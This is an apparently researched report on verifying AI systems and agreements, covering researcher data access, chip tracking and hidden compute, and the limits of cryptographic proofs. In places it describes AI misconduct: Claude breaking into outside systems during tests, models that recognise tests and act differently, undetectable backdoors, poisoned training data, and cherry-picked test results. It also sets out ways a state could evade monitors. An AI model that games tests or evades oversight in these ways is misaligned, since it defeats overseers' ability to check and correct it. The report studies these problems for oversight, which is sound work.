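|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | ±6 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10 | ±30 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 100 | ±300 |

Some sets of questions use less of the budget. If each person works in only one industry, separate counts for 18 industries use no more of it than a single count, because adding or removing a person changes only one of them. But a separate budget for each researcher protects people less than a shared one, because researchers can pool their answers. If four researchers with a budget of 2 each did so, the effective limit would be 8.

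### The Christchurch Call pilot

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded by founding the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and companies that works against terrorist content online. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to support OpenMined in building tools that outsiders could use to study recommendation algorithms. According to OpenMined's case study on the UK government's website, this first project ended on 11 November 2023. By then, four outside researchers had queried data at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform.

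| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 70 million, each showing the top post in a user's feed in one session | 10 million video recommendations |
| Main questions | Do posts and job adverts reach industries evenly? | Do the algorithms favour violent or sexually suggestive videos? |
| Safeguard | Differential privacy, with a budget set by LinkedIn | Staff approved each query by hand |
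| Findings | Technology, finance and law had two to three times the share of posts that they have of US jobs | The main algorithm recommended videos of every level of suggestiveness; two others recommended only milder ones |
| Recommendations going to the top 10% of items | 23% to 25% | 75% under the main algorithm |

OpenDP, whose software added the noise, describes LinkedIn's records. Most of the other details come from Wagh and colleagues. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The result on industries is weaker evidence about LinkedIn's algorithm, because people in technology and finance may use LinkedIn more.

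According to OpenMined's case study, every result was differentially private, but Wagh and colleagues say Dailymotion chose manual approval instead. If Wagh and colleagues are right, Dailymotion's staff had to notice for themselves when two questions that each looked harmless would together expose someone.

Beers and Toner say the researchers never saw the data, so the project did not need an extensive legal review. They conclude that AI companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. The pilot supports this for companies willing to take part, but it was small. According to OpenMined's case study, PySyft was also not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

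OpenMined has also worked with the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy. xD, a technology team at the US Census Bureau, described a plan to link the agencies' data across borders, starting with public trade figures, then synthetic data and finally private data.

Beers and Toner think the Dailymotion setup would also work for a chatbot's logs, for instance to measure how often it gives toxic replies. Anthropic already analyses such logs with a system called Clio, but Anthropic itself chooses the questions. Clio groups conversations by topic and reports only groups above a minimum size. Wagh and colleagues say it has processed over a million conversations.

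### Who approves the questions?

In all of OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the data's owner could refuse any question. Because the owner also has the code and the data, it could run the analysis privately and approve it only if it liked the answer. If three out of ten answers were embarrassing, the public might see only the other seven, all of them correct. With differential privacy, the owner could also refuse less openly, by setting a privacy budget so small that the added noise makes the answer useless.

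A public log of every question submitted, with the owner's reasons for each refusal, would make this harder to hide. But an owner that takes part voluntarily can also stop. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used, a year later. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that require companies to accept important research. They cite a proposed US law that would make social media companies share data with projects approved by the National Science Foundation.

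Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already gives researchers two kinds of access to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, explains that paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the platform, and that the platforms themselves vet the researchers. Paragraph 4 extends to internal data, such as the history of what a platform recommended to each user, and national regulators vet the researchers.

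The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for paragraph 4. Researchers must be studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or ways to reduce them. They can request data such as the results of experiments on users and records of content moderation. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides on the request and how the researchers get access. It has 80 working days to decide on the request, or longer if it gives reasons. A platform can ask for changes, but commercial secrecy does not automatically justify refusal. The regulator can respond to such concerns by requiring a more secure method of access.

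Remote data science could be one way for outsiders to study private data without receiving it. The regulator can also have researchers work inside a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but not take it away. Researchers may still see individual records there, which PySyft is designed to prevent.

Nobody had used any of these methods under paragraph 4 by mid-September 2026, because regulators had not approved any applications. They had received 49 by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). On 16 September, Bruns (2026) described in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* a talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller said regulators had still approved none.

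In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's failed application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 for falling short on five of seven requirements. They couldn't prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted better evidence that they could keep the data secure. That should be easier to show if researchers never receive the data, although they would still have to justify what they want to study.

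Article 40 now also applies to AI companies. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave it four months to comply. Researchers may then be able to request data about how people use ChatGPT, even if OpenAI objects to the research question.

### Should data owners control how AI uses their data?

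Andrew Trask and others at OpenMined propose attribution-based control, which would give data owners a say in how AI systems use their data even after that use begins. Owners would decide which of a system's answers their data may support, and users would decide whose data to rely on. A hospital could allow its records to be used in answers to doctors but not to insurers, and could withdraw the records later.

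In ordinary training, every document slightly changes the same weights, so it is hard to tell which documents produced an answer, and removing one completely may mean training the model again. The proposal would keep each owner's contribution separate, for example as a small model or a searchable collection, and combine the contributions only when someone asks a question.

Wagh and colleagues describe a network that could let outsiders study private data without receiving it. Someone proposes a computation, each data owner's machine checks it against the owner's rules and runs it locally, and other machines combine the results using multiparty computation or a similar tool. In a trial with simulated participants, 1,000 machines computed an average sleep score in about 59 seconds without revealing anyone's score.

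In another trial, six language models together answered multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They got 87.5% right, compared with 84.8% for the best single model. However, three of the models had 99.9% of the influence on the combined answers, so the owners of the other three could have withdrawn with almost no effect on the results. The trial also gave control to the owners of whole models, not to the people whose data had trained them.

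Wagh and colleagues argue that better control would persuade people to share far more data, and estimate that AI training uses less than 0.0001% of the world's data. But that figure only compares amounts of data, and much of the unused data may be duplicates or raw video that would add little to training.

A model that keeps contributions separate may also learn less than one that combines them. An owner who withdraws a fact can't stop the system from finding it elsewhere, or stop a user from training another model on answers the system has already given. Attribution conflicts with differential privacy, which ensures that each person's record hardly affects the result. Stronger privacy therefore makes it harder to tell what a particular record contributed.

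The owner's veto would protect a patient from an insurer, but it would also let an AI company keep its usage logs from a regulator. A law that adopted attribution-based control would therefore need an exception for audits, with someone other than the company deciding which questions qualify.

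## Could rival states use these tools to check an agreement?

An agreement between rival states is the hardest case for these tools, because no regulator can fine the United States or China for hiding records, as it could a company. A government can order its developers to help it cheat, and it may control the chips or even the factories that make them. Each side will also suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually let each state check what the other does in its known data centres without seeing its models. But they can't show that there is no secret data centre, so states would also have to count chips, measure power use and rely on people who know what their government is doing.

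The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons and mostly worked around it. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), their arms limitation treaties covered ready-to-use weapons, which each side could track by satellite. Under some treaties they also declared where the weapons were and let inspectors visit, but the inspectors mostly took simple measurements. Negotiators sometimes dropped rules that needed more intrusive checks. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests for this reason, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

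### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A treaty to dismantle warheads would need closer checks, because a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. But no state will let foreign inspectors see how its warheads work. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed solving this problem with a zero-knowledge proof that uses physics instead of algebra.

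Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors. An ordinary neutron image would reveal the design, so the warhead's owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. If the agreed total is 1,000 and 300 neutrons would reach a certain detector through a genuine warhead, the owner preloads that detector with 700. With a genuine warhead, the inspectors then see 1,000 at every detector, so the image is blank. A fake that let 400 neutrons reach that detector would produce 1,100 there.

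The owner could try to cheat by preloading 600 for the fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, one for the object under test and one for a warhead the inspectors already trust, such as one from a deployed missile they picked at random. The inspectors then decide which set goes with which object. If one set holds 700 and the other 600, they will see 1,100 and 900 half the time. As in the game with the balls and the bucket, repeating the test makes cheating almost certain to fail.

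Random variation could still reveal the secret. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, or about 17 for an average of 300 and about 32 for an average of 1,000. If the owner always preloaded exactly 700, the total would vary by only 17, and inspectors who took enough measurements could infer the 300. The owner therefore varies the preloaded counts in the same random way, so that the total varies by 32 whatever the object is.

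The 2014 results came from computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Glaser and colleagues built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek and colleagues at MIT tested a related method, which can tell isotopes apart, on warhead stand-ins that contained uranium. Both methods distinguished matching objects from fakes, but neither experiment used a real warhead.

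Even a perfect comparison of warheads doesn't show how many others a state has, and proofs about AI systems likewise don't show what other systems it has. Inspectors also can't rely on watching a state delete a model, because it may have kept a copy, whereas a dismantled warhead is gone.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues propose that each state declare its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. They define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The other side then has to check four things:

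- The declared computations really took place.
- They followed the agreed rules, for example on training data or safety tests.
- The declared clusters did no other large computations.
- There are no hidden clusters, or scattered chips that together do the work of one.

If all four are true, every large use of AI chips follows the rules. But a state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If the first three checks would each catch it 99% of the time and the last, for hidden clusters, only 20% of the time, it will build a hidden cluster and face a 20% risk of being caught. Better proofs of declared training runs would not change that risk.

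Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, each could cover all four checks without the others:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Where proofs and enclaves fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | AI chips sign records of what they run | The inspectors may not trust the chips | Enclaves and attestation belong here |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the traffic between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware | Taps tie a proof to a real run |
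| Analog sensors | Meters measure power or heat, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise | A proof could replace the repeated work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Staff may be loyal or afraid | None |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly | None |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | None |

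The layers also protect one another, because a state that wanted to sabotage its taps would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

### Why no proof can rule out another run

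A state could train one model in a declared data centre and prove every step, while secretly training a second model in a tunnel. The inspectors would receive the same commitments, tap records and proofs whether or not the second model existed, so no method of judging that evidence could reveal it. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the proofs are true in both cases. To detect a second model, the inspectors need evidence from outside the declared run.

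Inspectors can check for undeclared computation in a known data centre by counting the chips, working out how much computation they could have done, and subtracting the declared work. In a large cluster, however, a small error in the estimate could hide a training run above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the estimate could be off by 5%, the state could hide 10.8 million chip-hours. H100s that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, a typical speed in training, would need about 6.9 million chip-hours to reach the threshold.

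The state could also declare inefficient software and use the time this freed up for something else. Inspectors would notice only if they knew how fast the declared work should run.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text takes up little space, but chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging gradients. For a model with 405 billion weights, one set of gradients at two bytes each is 810 GB. A link carrying one megabyte a second could deliver 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, but would take more than nine days to send those gradients once.

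Checking that chips only run inference would let a state keep serving its existing models during a ban on large training runs. However, developers are getting better at training over slow links, and reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference because the model spends much of its training time generating answers. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying mainly on such checks. Verifying training itself is harder, but it would allow some training to continue under agreed limits.

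### Finding hidden chips

Scher and Thiergart would find hidden clusters by tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret buildings. A state could spread a training run over many small sites, but the chips come from a narrow supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) also notes that only a few companies have the computing power needed.

Under this approach, inspectors would register chips at the factory and then check random samples of them until the chips are destroyed. If 10,000 chips were missing from a register of one million, checking 500 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 99% of the time. But these checks would miss chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, so tracing the chips already in use would be a large job. A state with its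 own chip factories could also run a secret production line.

Chips could be designed to stop working without a regular licence from the inspectors, which would soon make a hidden cluster useless. But whoever controlled the licences could shut down the other side's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the host state issue its own licences while inspectors watch.

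Power use gives a weaker clue. At about 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, but a factory might draw as much. States can use satellites to look for unexplained waste heat or construction, but would struggle to find a data centre that was underground or underwater.

Secret projects also need people, who might expose them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of exposing a secret project, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one did. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 26%. These figures are optimistic, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Automation could also let projects run with fewer people, which would weaken this check just as AI became more powerful.

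### Whose hardware can both sides trust?

On-chip features need little extra equipment, but inspectors would have to trust data from the other side's chips. American inspectors would have little reason to trust a Huawei chip, nor would Chinese inspectors an NVIDIA one. Even without a deliberate back door, people with physical access can defeat current enclaves. Manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

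Network taps can be much simpler than AI chips, and both states could help design them. They could publish the design, watch the factory, scan every tap and take a random sample apart. This would probably expose a fault shared by many taps. But if only one tap in 1,000 contained a hidden transmitter, taking 30 apart would have a 3% chance of finding one. The host would therefore want to keep the taps off the internet and control what data leaves them. The inspectors would want cases that reveal tampering. Where the traffic is encrypted, the host would also have to share the keys.

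Peigné and colleagues suggest that early users could rely on attested network cards already in the cluster instead of taps. That would be easier to install but would again require trusting the manufacturer. They think any system meant to withstand a well-resourced state would need physical taps that the inspectors own.

The two sides could also build a small cluster that they guard together. The inspectors would supply the chips and guard the room, while the host guarded the space around it, blocked radio signals and searched people on their way out. The host would bring in its weights and data, the inspectors would repeat part of the declared training, and only the result would leave. If the host let only one kilobyte out each day, smuggling out 810 GB of weights would take more than two million years. But a valuable training trick might fit in one kilobyte, so the host would also want to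 read the messages.

The inspectors would also need chips that could repeat the host's work. If the host had trained the model on its own chips, the inspectors would have to bring in chips they didn't trust or ask the host to rewrite its software. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of imitating one AI chip on other hardware at around 10,000 times. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this difficulty because inspectors can check it on any computer they trust. They would still need a trustworthy tap.

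### How soon could states use them?

Scher and Thiergart consider several of these methods from the point of view of two states that are each determined to catch the other cheating:

| Method | What it would check or prevent | How feasible they think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Chips leaving their declared location | Possible immediately if states allow access |
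| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Many kinds of violation | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processor added to each AI chip | What the chip is doing | One version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years |
| Enclaves for model tests | Whether the right model took the test | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a powerful state |
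| Repeating declared work in a shared data centre | Whether training records are true | Difficult, because both sides must trust the data centre |
| Telling training from other work by power use | Large training runs | Probably difficult if the state tries to disguise them |

Most of the methods in the survey need years of research, but the survey suggests that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if a state lets inspectors count its chips in person, the chips don't need to be able to prove their own location. Such access is politically difficult because the inspectors would be inside some of the country's most sensitive buildings.

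Peigné and colleagues are more optimistic about proofs than about new chips. They estimate about 36 months for their own design and six to ten years for custom verification chips, but the two estimates have different end points. The shorter one ends at a proof of concept, which regulators could not yet use, while the longer one includes certifying the chips and installing them across whole clusters.

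They also expect open hardware, including the kind of secure processor Scher and Thiergart favour, to take even longer, because countries would have to agree on the design. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years covers only designing and testing one version. But rival states would also have to agree on the design of a tap, so the proof-based system could face a similar delay.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

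In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the total had passed 1,200 by 29 July. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Boaz Barak, one of the three researchers behind the warhead proposal, signed as an employee of OpenAI.

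The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in May to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

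By September both governments had confirmed the dialogue, which the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't let either side check what the other reports.

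In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would be harder to verify than a limit on training, because a weapon can carry a small model that runs on a single chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

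Some companies have started building verification equipment. The hardware company Amodo is combining network taps with repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A team funded by a government that Amodo doesn't name tries to defeat the methods, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. These tests should give better evidence than design estimates, though a few racks differ greatly from a data centre run by an uncooperative state.

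Researchers from the US and China are also working together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues call for verification research that both countries can trust, and say that more research and testing are needed to find arrangements acceptable to both. Joint work could keep either side from having to accept equipment that only the other understands.

If the United States and China wanted to stop large training runs now, they would have to use simpler methods than these tools. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the two countries that would restrict the scale of training and some AI research, and verification is central to it. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a self-described non-expert who posts as David (in Somerville) argues that a treaty to pause training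 today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about the models inside. The more advanced tools would let it reopen for permitted work.

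## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

A regulator or rival state that receives a valid proof learns that some committed data satisfies a formula. People still have to establish that it is the right data and that satisfying the formula makes anyone safer. Proofs therefore suit narrow claims, such as "the company now serves the model it tested," much better than broad ones, such as "the model is safe."

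Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that AI agents attach proofs to important actions to show that they comply with a written policy. Software would translate the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a company lets an agent pay an invoice only if the money goes to account 17 or account 42 and the payment p equals the invoiced amount v. For a payment to account a, the policy becomes

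(a − 17)² × (a − 42)² + (p − v)² = 0.

Paying an invoice of 900 in full to account 42 gives 0, so the agent can prove that it complied. Paying it to account 43 gives 676, so the agent can't prove compliance. But if account 42 belongs to a fraudster who talked someone into adding it to the list, paying it still gives 0 and the proof is valid. Gabbay calls this the specification gap and says cryptography alone cannot close it.

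### Claims that depend on somebody's judgement

Some claims can't be written as a formula of this kind because they depend on an opinion or an experiment. For example, deciding whether a model's written answers would really help someone make a weapon takes an expert. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call such an outside source an oracle. They prove that a prover can't always show that secret data passes a check involving an oracle without revealing the data, even if the verifier does a lot of work.

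One example is a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. Suppose there are 20 tests and about a million possible molecules, and each result is as unpredictable as a coin flip. Each molecule then has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 tests, and there is about a 37% chance that none does. A company that has no such molecule could pick a molecule at random and behave exactly as if it had passed. A buyer could expose the bluff only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, but a protocol that leads the buyer to the right molecule would also reveal an honest company's secret. The buyer could test all million molecules, but each extra test in the example doubles the number of molecules, so checking them all soon becomes impossible.

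The result doesn't apply to every check, and signatures offer a way around it. If the laboratory signs each test result, the company can prove that it holds signed passes for all the tests without showing the buyer the molecule. An expert who judges a model's answers could sign those judgements too, but the proof would show only what the expert decided, not whether the expert was right. The expert would also have to see the answers, and everyone else would have to trust the expert to be honest and keep the signing key safe.

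### Is the committed data the real data?

A proof of training ties a model to a dataset but doesn't show where the dataset came from. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a bank that suspects another company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The company could commit to the stolen records and produce a valid proof of training. The bank could show an auditor its own records for comparison, but that might break data protection law.

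In Sharma's solution, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training. The company publishes a commitment to each record it trains on, along with a proof of training. The bank then looks up each of the company's commitments and gives the auditor a short proof of whether the record is among its own, so the auditor never sees a record.

This works because identical records always produce identical commitments, but the same property lets anyone uncover a simple record by guessing, as with a plain hash. A thief could also avoid any matches by changing every record slightly.

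In Sharma's tests, between 5% and 100% of 4,096 training records came from the bank. The method identified all of these records and flagged no others, but Sharma did not test it against forged proofs. The models were also very simple, with at most 23 features per record. Sharma estimates that proving 100 training steps on 30,000 records would take about ten hours.

The design also lets a dishonest company train on one dataset and submit another for the bank's lookup. The company commits to its data once by column, for the proof of training, and once by row, for the lookup, and nothing yet forces the two commitments to match. Sharma describes a further proof that would link them but has not built it. Even with that proof, the lookup would cover only this bank's records. Showing that a model contains no stolen data at all would require every possible victim to publish a commitment.

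Honest companies can also commit to the wrong data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its model Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. If Anthropic had committed to the original transcripts and proved that they contained three incidents, the proof would have been valid but the total would have been wrong.

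Somebody therefore has to check what ought to be in the committed data, and it should not be the organisation under audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses a similar conflict of interest at a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. If the agency maintains the reference list that others use to check its system, it can approve its own changes. The paper favours having a regulator, a standards body or a group of interested parties keep the list.

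### A filter that misses one document in a hundred

Suppose a developer promises to remove hazardous biology from its training data. It commits to a collection of 100 million documents, runs a filter on all of them and proves that it did so. The proof is valid however many hazardous documents the filter misses. If 10,000 of the documents are hazardous, 100 remain if the filter catches 99% of them, and 5,000 remain if it catches half.

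An auditor would struggle to find the 100 by sampling. They make up about one in a million of the remaining documents, so a random sample would need about three million documents to have a 95% chance of including one. The developer could also prove that the filter catches 99% of a set of labelled examples. But experts would have to label the examples, and the hazardous documents in the collection might be harder to recognise than the examples. Somebody would also have to work out whether a model could learn anything dangerous from the 100.

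Data can also be harmful without looking dangerous. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers don't want. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that a real dataset, not designed to cause trouble, passed OpenAI's filter but still contained examples that encouraged misalignment. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), removing the harmful actions from a dataset did not remove its harmful effect.

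A developer could prove that it had screened every training document individually and still not know how the whole collection would affect the model. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in small models, the same examples can have little effect in one training set and cause misalignment in another.

### Does passing a test make a model safe?

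Baker and colleagues point out that even if states can verify that a model scores below some level on a test, they need a separate analysis to know whether this addresses the danger. In the secret test described earlier, a model passed if it correctly answered fewer than 100 of 500 questions about biological weapons. Suppose only 30 of those questions concern the steps where people trying to make such a weapon usually fail. A model that answers those 30 and 60 others scores 90 and passes. A model that answers 110 easier questions but none of the 30 fails, although it would be much less useful to an attacker.

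A test can also miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They suggest that verified training could help when the customer specifies the training procedure, but say it is much harder to protect a customer who also relies on the provider's expertise.

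A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software changed how cars behaved during emissions tests. The cars on the road had the same software as the cars in the laboratory, so proving that the software matched would not have helped.

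A language model could do this without being programmed to, since it may notice signs that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also warns that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.

A test may not take place under the stated conditions. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A proof of inference could have shown that Claude received those instructions and gave its replies, but not that the instructions were false, because the network connection was not part of the computation being proved.

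### The best of ten tests

A developer can also choose which result to prove. Suppose a model passes a regulator's test if it answers fewer than 100 of 500 questions correctly, and the questions are drawn at random from a larger pool. A model that can answer 22% of the pool would score 110 on average, but it has about a 13% chance of scoring below 100 on any one set. If the developer privately tries ten random sets, the model has about a 75% chance of passing at least one. The developer can then publish a valid proof of that result without disclosing the other nine.

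The developer can't prove that it ran no other tests, for the same reason it can't prove there was no undeclared training run. But the regulator can make any other tests irrelevant by choosing the questions after the developer has committed to the weights. If the developer has to choose the tests, it could publish the full list in advance, and the regulator could treat any missing result as a failure.

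Fresh questions also help when a developer has trained its model to do well on a known test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to improve a model's scores on public safety tests, with each attempt training the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also improved the model's results on a test the agents had not used. The scores on the original tests alone could not have shown that the improvement extended beyond those tests.

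### Which claims fit a proof?

The table compares what people might want to know with what a developer could prove:

| Claim | What a proof can show | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are using the model that passed the test | The tested weights produced the answer | Whether the test was a good one |
| Training stayed below a computation limit | The declared run's total was below the limit | Whether models below the limit can still be dangerous |
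| The developer trained on a listed dataset | The weights came from the committed data | Whether the data is harmless and lawfully obtained |
| The model is unbiased | It met one measure of fairness on a committed set of cases | Whether the measure is right and the cases are typical |
| The model is safe | It scored below 100 on 500 committed questions | Which dangers the questions leave out |
| The model is aligned | It gave certain answers to certain prompts | How it would behave in other situations |

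Proofs are well suited to claims about which model is in use, how much computation a training run took and which dataset it used, although proving the training of a large model is not yet practical. There is no agreed formula for "unbiased", "safe" or "aligned", so somebody has to choose a measurable substitute, and that choice can determine the result.

Scaramuzza and colleagues, for example, mention a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to check two measures of fairness. For a model that approves loans, demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group. Equalised odds requires the approval rate to be the same across groups among people who would repay, and also among those who wouldn't.

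Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A model that approves exactly those 100 people satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, since it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A model that approves 50 people in each group, including as many as possible who would repay, satisfies demographic parity. But it violates equalised odds, because it refuses ten people in the first group who would repay and approves ten in the second who wouldn't. To satisfy both standards, a model would have to approve people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate, which would make it useless to a lender. A developer could pick either standard and prove its model met it, but cryptography can't determine which standard the law should use.

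### Certificates instead of access

A company that can offer a proof has a new excuse for refusing to show outsiders anything else. Scaramuzza and colleagues designed their system for companies that face legal demands for transparency but want to keep their models and data secret. They intend the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still decides whether the company complies with the law, but a company might prefer to treat a valid proof as enough to establish compliance.

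This would be a serious loss because a person with access can notice something nobody thought to ask about, whereas a certificate covers only a question written down in advance. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing to share transcripts with outsiders. White-box audits also depend on auditors being free to follow up on surprises.

Some important questions are also about what is missing from the records. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their safety claims, an approach that had already led to a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators would test, for example, whether monitoring software covers all of a company's internal use of AI agents. The company could prove that it had run the monitor on every transcript it committed to, but it would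 take someone with access to the company to discover a team whose agents left no transcripts.

The usual reply is that without a certificate, people would realistically have only the company's word. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on Anthropic's August report alone when they assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even a narrow proof, such as one showing that a stated set of weights produced the reported test scores, would have given the reviewers a fact that did not depend on Anthropic's honesty.

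That is a good argument for certificates where outsiders have only self-reports, but a poor one for giving up access they already have. Jurkovic and colleagues themselves expect different terms in future reviews. To stop companies from offering certificates in place of access, a law could require certificates for narrow claims and state that having one is never grounds for refusing an inspection.

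## Could the mathematics or the code behind these tools fail?

Requiring certificates would achieve little if developers could forge them. Most of these tools are secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. In 2026 AI models began to find new attacks. By early December some proofs based on elliptic curves looked unsafe, but no published result had broken the hash-based kind that FlashProve and Sable use. Mistakes in code are a separate danger and have already let attackers forge proofs.

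### What each tool assumes

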